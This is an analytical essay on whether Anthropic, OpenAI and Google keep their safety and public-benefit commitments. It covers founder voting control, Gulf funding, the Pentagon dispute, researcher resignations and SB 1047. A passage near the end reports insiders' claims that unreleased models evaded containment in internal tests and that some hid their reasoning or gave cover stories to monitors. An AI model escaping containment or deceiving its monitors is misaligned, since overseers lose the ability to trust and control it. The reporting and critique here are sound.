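Anthropic gave its founders a separate kind of power when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Under its October 2026 filing, a company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust picks. If no majority of the founders agrees, their company votes the share the way public shareholders vote. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic told investors that buyers of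 its ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported a price of $83 a share for the November sale, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that price, each founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, and the seven pledges together were worth about $112 billion. Anthropic has also put shares worth about $70 billion, or 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund.

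The pledge involves a great deal of money, and it is much easier to check than a promise to benefit humanity because it commits each founder to giving away a specific share, 80%. But it leaves the founders' power intact. After the gifts, they would together own less than 2% of Anthropic but still control 50.1% of the vote.

A good argument for the founders' control is that it stops shareholders who want faster growth from voting down expensive safety measures. But it also keeps shareholders from objecting if the founders become reckless, which leaves the trust as the main check. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. In a serious dispute, Anthropic's staff, many of whom own shares, might therefore cast the deciding votes. The public, whom the company exists to benefit, would have no vote except as minority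 shareholders.

### Money from the Gulf

Like OpenAI, Anthropic says it needs to be at the frontier, and this is extremely expensive. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at about $800 billion.

In a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators". He was not happy about it, but he argued that the region had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest and that without this money Anthropic would find it harder to stay at the frontier. He called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth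 fund joined an Anthropic funding round that September.

Amodei expected people to call this hypocrisy, since he had argued against letting authoritarian governments gain power over AI. He answered that he had mainly opposed building large data centres in the Gulf, which would give those governments some control over the supply of AI, whereas Anthropic wanted purely financial investors. He also argued that a company can campaign for a rule that binds everybody and still do what its competitors do if the campaign fails.

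The second answer is sound as far as consistency goes, since someone who supports higher taxes is not a hypocrite for paying only what the law requires. The first is weaker. As Amodei saw, investors who might put in more money later have some influence even without a vote, because the company will not want to offend them. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without giving anything in return, and to refuse if investors asked for more.

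Taken literally, a promise to benefit all of humanity includes dictators, so this did not break it. But the memo undermines the more demanding idea that AI should not make the powerful more powerful. OpenAI made a similar promise in its Charter, to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and Amodei has often warned of the danger himself. Anthropic, however, had not promised to turn down money from autocrats. It acted against one of its leader's professed aims for the sake of another, and he told his staff so, which is better than pretending there was no conflict.

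### Military work

It is harder to say that a weapon benefits humanity, because it is meant to be used against people. The labs usually reply that everyone gains if democracies are strong enough to deter their enemies. People who accept that argument can want AI companies to supply the armed forces without contradicting themselves, but that leaves the question of which uses the companies should rule out.

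In July 2025 the US Department of Defense made agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that all four companies, including Anthropic, had a close relationship with the department.

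Anthropic did set two limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion, explains that the company loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude to wage "lethal autonomous warfare" or carry out "mass surveillance of Americans". Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the second day.

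The government retaliated quickly. Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the department's supply chain, a label that shut Claude out of military systems, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using it. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

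Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to punish the company for its views. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this distinction as the main point of the case. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably agree to do so.

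Whatever the courts decide, the dispute is strong evidence that Anthropic was sincere. The company had two precise restrictions, a powerful customer told it to drop them, and it refused, knowing that this could be costly. Its shares later sold for more than expected, but nobody at Anthropic could have counted on that in February.

However, the restrictions protect less than a promise to benefit humanity might suggest. The second forbids mass surveillance only of Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. There may be legal and commercial reasons for this wording, since US law also protects Americans more than foreigners from US government surveillance. But a company that took its purpose literally would have to explain how mass surveillance of everyone else is compatible with it.

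OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Altman said the agreement also included limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so OpenAI may not have accepted everything Anthropic refused. The timing still weakened Anthropic's position, because a customer can more easily ignore one supplier's conditions when another is ready to replace it. OpenAI had removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024.

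Google went further in the same direction. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a project to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025. Hassabis and a colleague explained that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to protect people and support national security.

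DeepMind's 2017 promise that AI should remain under "meaningful human control" would not have ruled out weapons, since an officer who approves every strike arguably satisfies it. Google's 2018 list did rule them out, and an outsider could have checked whether Google was keeping to it. Google dropped that pledge five months before the Pentagon agreement, so the agreement did not break it. Employees who had stayed at Google because of the list have much the same grievance as the people who relied on Anthropic's promise to pause.

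## What do researchers who quit say against their employers?

The best-known critics who left OpenAI in 2024 accused it of breaking its promises. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, instead said that its staff understood the danger and raced anyway. These critics did not call their arguments internal criticism or immanent critique, but the distinction is useful here because better leaders could keep the promises OpenAI was accused of breaking, but might not be able to fix the problem Coxon described.

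### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic with former colleagues. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the group did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology and thought they did not take safety seriously enough. Some said personal conflicts between Amodei and Altman also played a part.

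In its announcement at the time, OpenAI mentioned none of this. It wished the group well and said their new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from accounts given after the two companies had become rivals, when each had a reason to favour its own version.

The founders' complaint was internal criticism because they still shared OpenAI's aim of building AGI safely but objected to the people in charge. Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave and pursue your own.

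### Leike and the missing computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote to this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

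Fortune reported later that month that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Its sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check this. The promise was smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that capacity then grew fivefold, OpenAI would have owed the team only 4% of the new total, which would be hard to argue was too much.

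Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. But OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members into other research groups. In August 2024 Altman said the company would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The original promise was for controlling superhuman systems. The new one is looser because it could include work OpenAI would have to do anyway, such as stopping today's ChatGPT from giving harmful advice.

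Leike's charge is a clear case of internal criticism. OpenAI had published a promise it could have kept, and he thought it had put other things first. Within two weeks he joined Anthropic to do similar research, so he evidently did not think every frontier lab was bound to fail in the same way.

### Kokotajlo and the price of criticism

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

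Vox published the terms in May 2024. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then found his signature on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. He may not have read them closely, but a chief executive is responsible for what he signs. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

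A company whose Charter puts its duty to humanity first can still keep trade secrets, but it should not threaten to take people's savings for telling the public that it is behaving dangerously. This was another internal failing, which OpenAI could correct quickly once the public knew about it.

Anthropic had also used such terms, though less harshly. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He accepted that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

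### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter on 9 February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at the company. He did not identify a broken promise or give an example. About two weeks later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but nothing in his letter connects the two events. Anthropic thanked him for his work and told CNN that he had not been its head of safety.

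Sharma's letter shows that a senior researcher felt pressure to compromise. The letter is too vague to show whether the company gave in to that pressure, or whether the company's own ideals created it.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, announced her resignation in the New York Times two days after Sharma. She objected to the ads OpenAI had just begun to test in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, their relationships and their religious doubts, and she feared that ads based on what they had said could manipulate them. OpenAI had said that it would label the ads and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow these rules, but thought the company was creating a strong financial incentive to override them later.

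Her argument could be the start of an immanent critique. OpenAI says ads help it offer ChatGPT to people who cannot pay, so its wish to benefit everyone might lead it to exploit the people it wanted to help. But Hitzig suggested ways to avoid this, such as charging businesses more to subsidise free users and giving independent bodies real power over personal data. If these measures would work, the ideal of broad access is sound and OpenAI only needs better safeguards for it.

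### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, mostly at OpenAI. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious.

He announced his resignation in seven posts on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, dated the announcement to Monday, but the Associated Press report that MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) confirms it was Tuesday. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's, according to the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree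 With Jacob*.

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

His charge against OpenAI is internal, because the company professes concern for humanity and its people could in principle take that concern more seriously. His charge against Anthropic is closer to immanent critique, because he blames the reasoning that is supposed to make the company safe. The reasoning is that careful people must build AI before careless ones do, but this requires them to keep up with the careless ones.

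Anthropic is also a rough test of whether more sincere leaders would solve the problem. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough, and they hired many people who shared their fears. If Coxon is right, they still ended up in the same race.

But his evidence falls short of a complete immanent critique, which has to show that a norm has caused its own violation. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His worry is reasonable, but it is a prediction. Coxon could reply that racing towards superintelligence is irresponsible even if the company completes every test. This would explain why he condemned Anthropic without having seen it cut corners,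 but a critic would still need to show that the company's caution helped cause the race.

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon did not say what people should do about the danger. This is fair if she meant ordinary readers, but he did propose steps for governments and companies. He wrote that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and that a private company should not decide by itself to begin the last stage of the race.

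Anthropic responded by pointing to its safeguards, which it called some of the strongest in the industry. Amodei went further, telling CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But in an essay published the day before, he had called for slower development and said this did not mean halting training. paddo concluded that Amodei had accepted Coxon's account of the problem but rejected his solution, and had given up nothing by agreeing with him. That criticism was reasonable at the time. Anthropic did give something up in November, when it paused releases of new advanced models, but this fell short of the ban on improving models that Coxon had in mind.

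### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. He wrote that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He considered the risk from current models low.

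Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said in a personal capacity that AI developers continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, according to Nolan. He wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align their models, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

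These statements are in some ways better evidence than Coxon's, because Hubinger and Marks had worked on the problem directly, whereas Coxon had trained models and had been at Anthropic for only four months. The admission that there is no plan is also relevant to a rule Anthropic set in 2023, which was to assume that superhuman AI might be uncontrollable until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Hubinger's remarks suggest that it still lacked such evidence three years later. That is hard to reconcile with racing, though it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop at once, since the job it had set itself in that case was to sound the alarm, and Hubinger was arguably doing so.

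Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, concluded that the exchange exposed "not hypocrisy but a trap", because everyone feared the technology and nobody believed they could stop alone. This describes well what Coxon, Hubinger and Marks said. But people can be wrong about being trapped, and a company that profits from continuing has a motive to believe it has no choice.

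Staff at both labs were still worried two months later. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave cover stories to the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

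OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It added that it might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Anthropic announced its pause on releases six days after the report. The timing suggests that staff concerns may have contributed, but the company was probably already considering a pause.

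Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were and might put profits first. Coxon had said almost the opposite, that executives were afraid in private but tried to sound sensible in the press, and Marks also thought that senior people were more worried. Both accounts could be true, because the staff who spoke to Mills may work at different companies from the leaders Coxon and Marks had in mind. A board could replace leaders who don't understand the danger with people who do, but if the leaders understand it and still feel unable to stop, new ones would probably feel the same pressure.

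### What leaving and staying can achieve

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes some of them stay long enough to try voice.

Hirschman pointed out that exit can weaken voice. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about education may be the first to move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people most likely to fight for improvements. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, which had fewer people to argue for caution after Anthropic's founders left, and fewer still after Leike followed them. This could partly explain the contrast Coxon saw between the two companies' staffs, because Anthropic had hired some of the people who took the danger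 most seriously.

Leaving can also let someone speak more forcefully from outside. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon addressed demonstrators outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on AI systems that build better AI. An employee could hardly have done that and kept his job. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, together with the press coverage, led OpenAI to release its former staff within days. But that demand was specific and easy to meet. Nobody who resigned has persuaded a lab to make the much larger sacrifice of no longer developing stronger models.

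Employees have more influence when many of them threaten to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless he returned. He was back within five days. Although OpenAI can replace worried researchers one at a time, it could not have survived losing that many employees at once. If a large share of a lab's staff made the same threat over safety, its leaders would have to take it seriously.

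Hirschman also explained why people stay in an organisation they think is dangerous. Resigning does not protect them from what the organisation does to the world, and the worse it gets, the more important it can seem to stay and prevent disaster. He thought this reasoning had kept officials who opposed the Vietnam War in the US government for too long. Their superiors got used to their objections and could discount them. Safety researchers face the same risk if a lab lets them say that its product might kill everyone and then carries on as before. They can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what would make them leave and telling their managers.

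### How much weight the testimony deserves

Former employees are most reliable about things they saw themselves. Leike knew how much computing power his team received, and Kokotajlo had read the agreement he refused to sign. Predictions of extinction are much less certain, even from someone as well informed as Hubinger. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or something similarly bad. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming because it covers only the next ten years, but many researchers without his access were also seriously worried. Security experts quoted in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

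Coxon's finances give little reason to doubt him. He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, and he also criticised OpenAI, in which he still held equity. Hubinger and Marks spoke shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when bad publicity might have been expensive for the company. This makes them more credible, but perhaps only a little, because Anthropic itself warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, and investors still paid more than expected.

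The law may explain why so much of this testimony is vague. Confidentiality agreements usually protect technical details even when a company has dropped its ban on criticism. Since January 2026, a California law has protected lab employees who report catastrophic dangers. But it mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage those risks, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. When someone leaves without giving examples, outsiders often can't tell whether he has none or isn't free to share them.

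Unhappy employees are also more likely to resign in public, so a few resignations are weak evidence of what most of Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees think. But over 1,000 people at AI companies signed a letter in July supporting tools to slow development, so some who stay share the concern. Others may keep quiet because they think the danger is small, need the job, or believe a public dispute would help a less careful rival. An anonymous survey of everyone at each lab would be better evidence of staff opinion than resignations or silence.

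## Why do people who fear AI criticise the labs founded for safety?

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics have never worked at a frontier lab and think AI could kill everyone. They accuse Anthropic, which was founded to reduce this danger, of adding to it. Anthropic can't dismiss them as people who don't take the risk seriously, and their evidence is mostly letters, announcements and product releases that anyone can check.

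### Ellen's test for Anthropic

Remmelt Ellen has supported researchers at AI Safety Camp, a training programme. In 2025 he argued at length that Anthropic's founders and their close colleagues had acted as "moderate accelerationists", speeding up AI while giving flawed reasons why this would make it safer.

Ellen thought people in the field were arguing about particular releases and policies without judging Anthropic by its original reason for existing. He therefore asked whether its founders had put safety first, as they said they would, and whether their example had started a race to the top. If it had, the field should keep supporting the company, but his answer was "a strong no".

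He makes five charges against Anthropic's leaders. They scaled up OpenAI's GPT models, then started a company that competed on capabilities. They lobbied for rules that required little of it, and they built ties with weapons contractors and the US military. They also campaigned about speculative risks that were cheap to address while playing down existing harms that would be expensive to fix.

Ellen says that his critique is "not a balanced analysis". He skips Anthropic's technical safety research because he thinks none of it could justify the acceleration, and he admits that leaving out the staff's other good work "feels unfair". His candour helps readers, but his argument is still incomplete. To show that a company has done more harm than good, he has to count the good, and he mostly assumes that it was small.

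Ellen also sees a pattern in the field's history, in which people who distrust one lab start another, and the new lab comes to depend on a large technology company for money and computing power. On his account, the search for trustworthy builders keeps producing more competitors. This makes his argument resemble an immanent critique, though he doesn't call it one.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

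After talking with Amodei, Moskovitz and Gwern believed that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Mikhail Samin, another critic who fears AI, reported in November 2025 that Nishad Singh, one of the FTX executives who invested in 2022, had the same understanding. Samin didn't name his source, and nobody has produced a written promise.

The argument became public when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. In the discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a critic contrasted the alleged promise with the launch announcement, in which Anthropic said the models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". Some people replied that Claude 3 had barely moved the frontier. Except on one test of graduate-level science, it did little better than the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released a year earlier, and it did worse than a newer version.

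Anthropic did not use this defence. A commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a LessWrong post about its next model, reported that the company said in reply to their question that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

The commenter thought this was consistent with the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic decided whether to release a model based on the harm it could do, regardless of what rivals had released. That rule is coherent, and in one way it is stricter than staying behind rivals, because a rival's dangerous release doesn't justify another. But staying behind was also meant to avoid making rivals hurry, which a new model can do even if it is harmless in its users' hands.

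Another participant in *Anthropic AI made the right call* concluded that Anthropic had broken no commitment about deployment, but mostly believed the reports that senior staff had privately given people the impression it would hold back. One LessWrong user listed six explanations for the confusion, ranging from supporters reading too much into Amodei's words to Amodei lying to them or to himself.

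The dates best fit the explanation that Anthropic changed its plan. Gwern spoke to Amodei in October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By April 2023, Anthropic was telling investors that it wanted to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, according to a presentation TechCrunch obtained. This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to lead, since its rivals would also improve in 18 months, but it is hard to reconcile with holding back.

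Changing the plan after ChatGPT could have been reasonable, but the company should itself have told the people who had invested or taken jobs on the old understanding. Ellen says they learned of the new plan from a journalist. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the original understanding as "not a hard public commitment", and says Anthropic still had not publicly clarified its commitments when it released its next model. By then people had been arguing about the question in public for months, so Anthropic almost certainly knew about it.

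This complaint can hold even if the release did no harm. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* suggests that Anthropic's presence at the frontier had improved OpenAI's safety research and commitments. Another LessWrong commenter thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, but still judged that its leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own actions.

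### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, was trying to pass SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a plan for preventing catastrophes and to test their models well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that the models would not cause one. A new state agency would have issued guidance, and the state could have sued a careless developer before anyone was hurt. The bill covered only models trained with at least roughly ten times the computing power that Anthropic had told investors its planned frontier model would need. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

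Anthropic (2024) told the legislature on 23 July that it did not support the bill in its current form. It wanted to drop the proposed agency and let each company decide what went into its safety plan. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a substandard plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safeguards worked best, so the state might enforce the wrong ones.

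Ellen and Samin both see this as an attempt to escape accountability, but Samin overstates it. He writes that Anthropic opposed requiring safety plans, opposed any enforcement before harm, and wanted to remove the bill's whistleblower protections. In its letter, Anthropic accepted some enforcement before harm and a duty to publish a safety plan. It asked legislators to limit the whistleblower protections to reports of false statements about a company's plan or failures to follow it. That is still a significant cut, because it might not have protected an employee who thought the plan itself was too weak.

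Anthropic had wanted much more a year earlier. In July 2023, by Samin's account, Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require testing and auditing at regular points during training, and that models should have to meet certain standards before release. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic cited his testimony as evidence of the danger but did not mention that it now opposed a similar remedy from California. It did explain that it was cautious because its own policy was less than a year old and applying it to a product launch had revealed many ambiguities. That is a fair reason to change one's mind about what a law should contain, but Anthropic could have said that it had changed its mind.

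Liability after the fact is also badly suited to the disasters Anthropic fears most. It deters companies by making them expect to pay for the harm they cause, but no court would exist after human extinction, and a disaster that killed millions could cost more than any company owns. The exception for imminent risks would help only if someone outside the company could detect them in advance, and Anthropic wanted to abolish the agency that would have received companies' plans.

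Wiener accepted many of the changes and called the amendments "very reasonable" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Fortune (2024) reported that they removed the new regulator. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this.

Samin thinks Anthropic's August letter to the governor fell well short of support for the bill. He points out that people who write to the governor about a bill should put their position in the subject line. Anthropic didn't do this in August, though it had in its July letter to the legislature. He also counts five of Anthropic's requests as fully met, three as partly met and only one as refused. Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version it had proposed, and listed three requests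 that the amendments had not addressed, including one to drop the checks that cloud companies would have to run on large customers.

Anthropic had committed to supporting the bill only if legislators accepted all its changes, so it broke no promise by not fully endorsing it. It was also more supportive of the bill than its rivals were. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, Google and Meta had raised concerns about the bill, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. A more supportive letter might not have changed his mind, but Anthropic would have lost little by sending one, and it had told him that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away.

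The letter to Newsom also gives critics a good argument against what Anthropic did next. Anthropic warned him that if the law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, and thought prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. In 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but he wrote that such laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency". That year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill based on disclosure, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The veto of SB 1047 made it sensible to support a bill that could pass, but it doesn't explain why Amodei treated transparency as the most that states should require.

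Critics still found Anthropic's proposals modest in 2026. Early that year, Hashim asked in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* why they were "so timid" if Amodei believed extreme danger was close. In June, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that the duties Anthropic proposed for developers were "not ambitious". In September, Amodei called for slower development, which partly answered these criticisms.

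### Can scaling be responsible?

Soon after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, critics attacked both its name and its contents. Habryka thought the name implied three things he considered false: that acting responsibly is mainly a matter of how fast a company scales, that a company clearly can scale responsibly, and that it should keep scaling by default. Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, objected that the policy lacked core parts of ordinary risk management and gave a "rosy and misleading picture". He would have started from existing risk management standards.

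Habryka accused Anthropic of assuming that it should keep scaling AI, much as a bank with a policy on responsible lending assumes that it should keep lending, even if it doesn't claim that every loan is safe. Anthropic had reason to hesitate under its own pessimistic scenario, because if nobody can control superhuman AI, no scaling is responsible beyond some point.

Paul Christiano, who had recently become one of Anthropic's trustees, defended such policies without claiming they made AI development safe. He thought rapid development would remain risky even under very good policies, and that an enforced global pause would reduce the risk further. In his view, a policy like Anthropic's made a pause more likely if safeguards were not ready in time, and gave outsiders something specific to criticise. He also expected voluntary policies to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would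 have "significant reservations" if he thought they made it harder.

Christiano's defence was useful because events could prove it wrong. His point about pauses became much weaker in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. His prediction about regulation held up better, since some laws now require plans like the ones the labs first wrote voluntarily.

The dispute over SB 1047 shows that a voluntary policy can also help a company resist regulation. In its July letter, Anthropic cited its own policy as proof that safety plans worked and imposed a reasonable burden, then argued that because the policy was new, the state should not decide what the plans contained. Critics who feared that voluntary policies would delay stricter laws were partly right too.

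### Samin on Anthropic's candour

Samin's main complaint is that Anthropic tells different audiences different things. "Anthropic is not our friend," he wrote in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts. He accused Jack Clark, the co-founder in charge of its policy work, of talking about alignment in public but sounding much like OpenAI's lobbyists on extinction in meetings with officials. For evidence, he told readers to ask the officials.

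In his longer post of November 2025, Samin again relies on unnamed people for much of his account of what Anthropic said in private, but readers can check some of his other examples. In 2025 Clark warned that fines under New York's RAISE Act, a proposed AI safety law, were "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill applied only to models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, which small companies cannot afford.

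Samin also traced Anthropic's promise to define the next level of safety tests before it trained a model that reached the current one. Anthropic dropped the promise in October 2024, seven months before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It did not announce the change and acknowledged it only in the notes to a later version of the policy. A company may revise its policy, but people who hadn't heard about this change could not object to it.

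When Anthropic gave up its non-disparagement agreements in 2024, McCandlish said that some of them had been unclear about whether the people who signed could disclose them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his had been very explicit that he could not.

The most serious example is Amodei's statement in July 2025 that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would have no way to control AI. This reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's 2023 rule, which was to assume the worst until it had evidence of safety. However, Amodei may have been rejecting only the claim that control is impossible, not the weaker claim that it might fail.

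Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought Samin was trying more to lower trust in Anthropic than to understand it. He said that calling a company "untrustworthy" means little unless the critic states a standard and compares the company with others, and that leaders sometimes honestly change their minds. Anthropic has also volunteered bad news. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of the company's August report, that Anthropic had revealed "rather alarming" information that it did not have to disclose. He admitted that he had been wrong to expect little from these reports.

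### Does it matter which lab builds it?

Anthropic's honesty is a side issue for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose argument applies equally to sincere and cynical labs. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website. They compare these techniques to alchemy because engineers can produce powerful systems without understanding them.

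They also think people have been too polite about it. One chapter is called "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist". In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky says that someone "just has to say what's actually happening".

Samin makes their point by asking what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone a bit earlier than OpenAI would have. It does no good if every lab's system would be fatal. But if careful testing can make the difference between a safe system and a fatal one, it matters a great deal who builds it. Anthropic and these critics disagree about how hard alignment is, and showing that Anthropic contradicts itself won't settle that disagreement.

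Zach Robinson, who was then also a trustee of Anthropic, objected that presenting doom as inevitable does not help solve the problem. He cited forecasts from 2022 that put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.4% to 3%. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't think doom is inevitable, since they believe people can avoid it by not building the machine. Hubinger's estimate from inside Anthropic, more than 10% within a decade, is also far above the forecasts Robinson cited.

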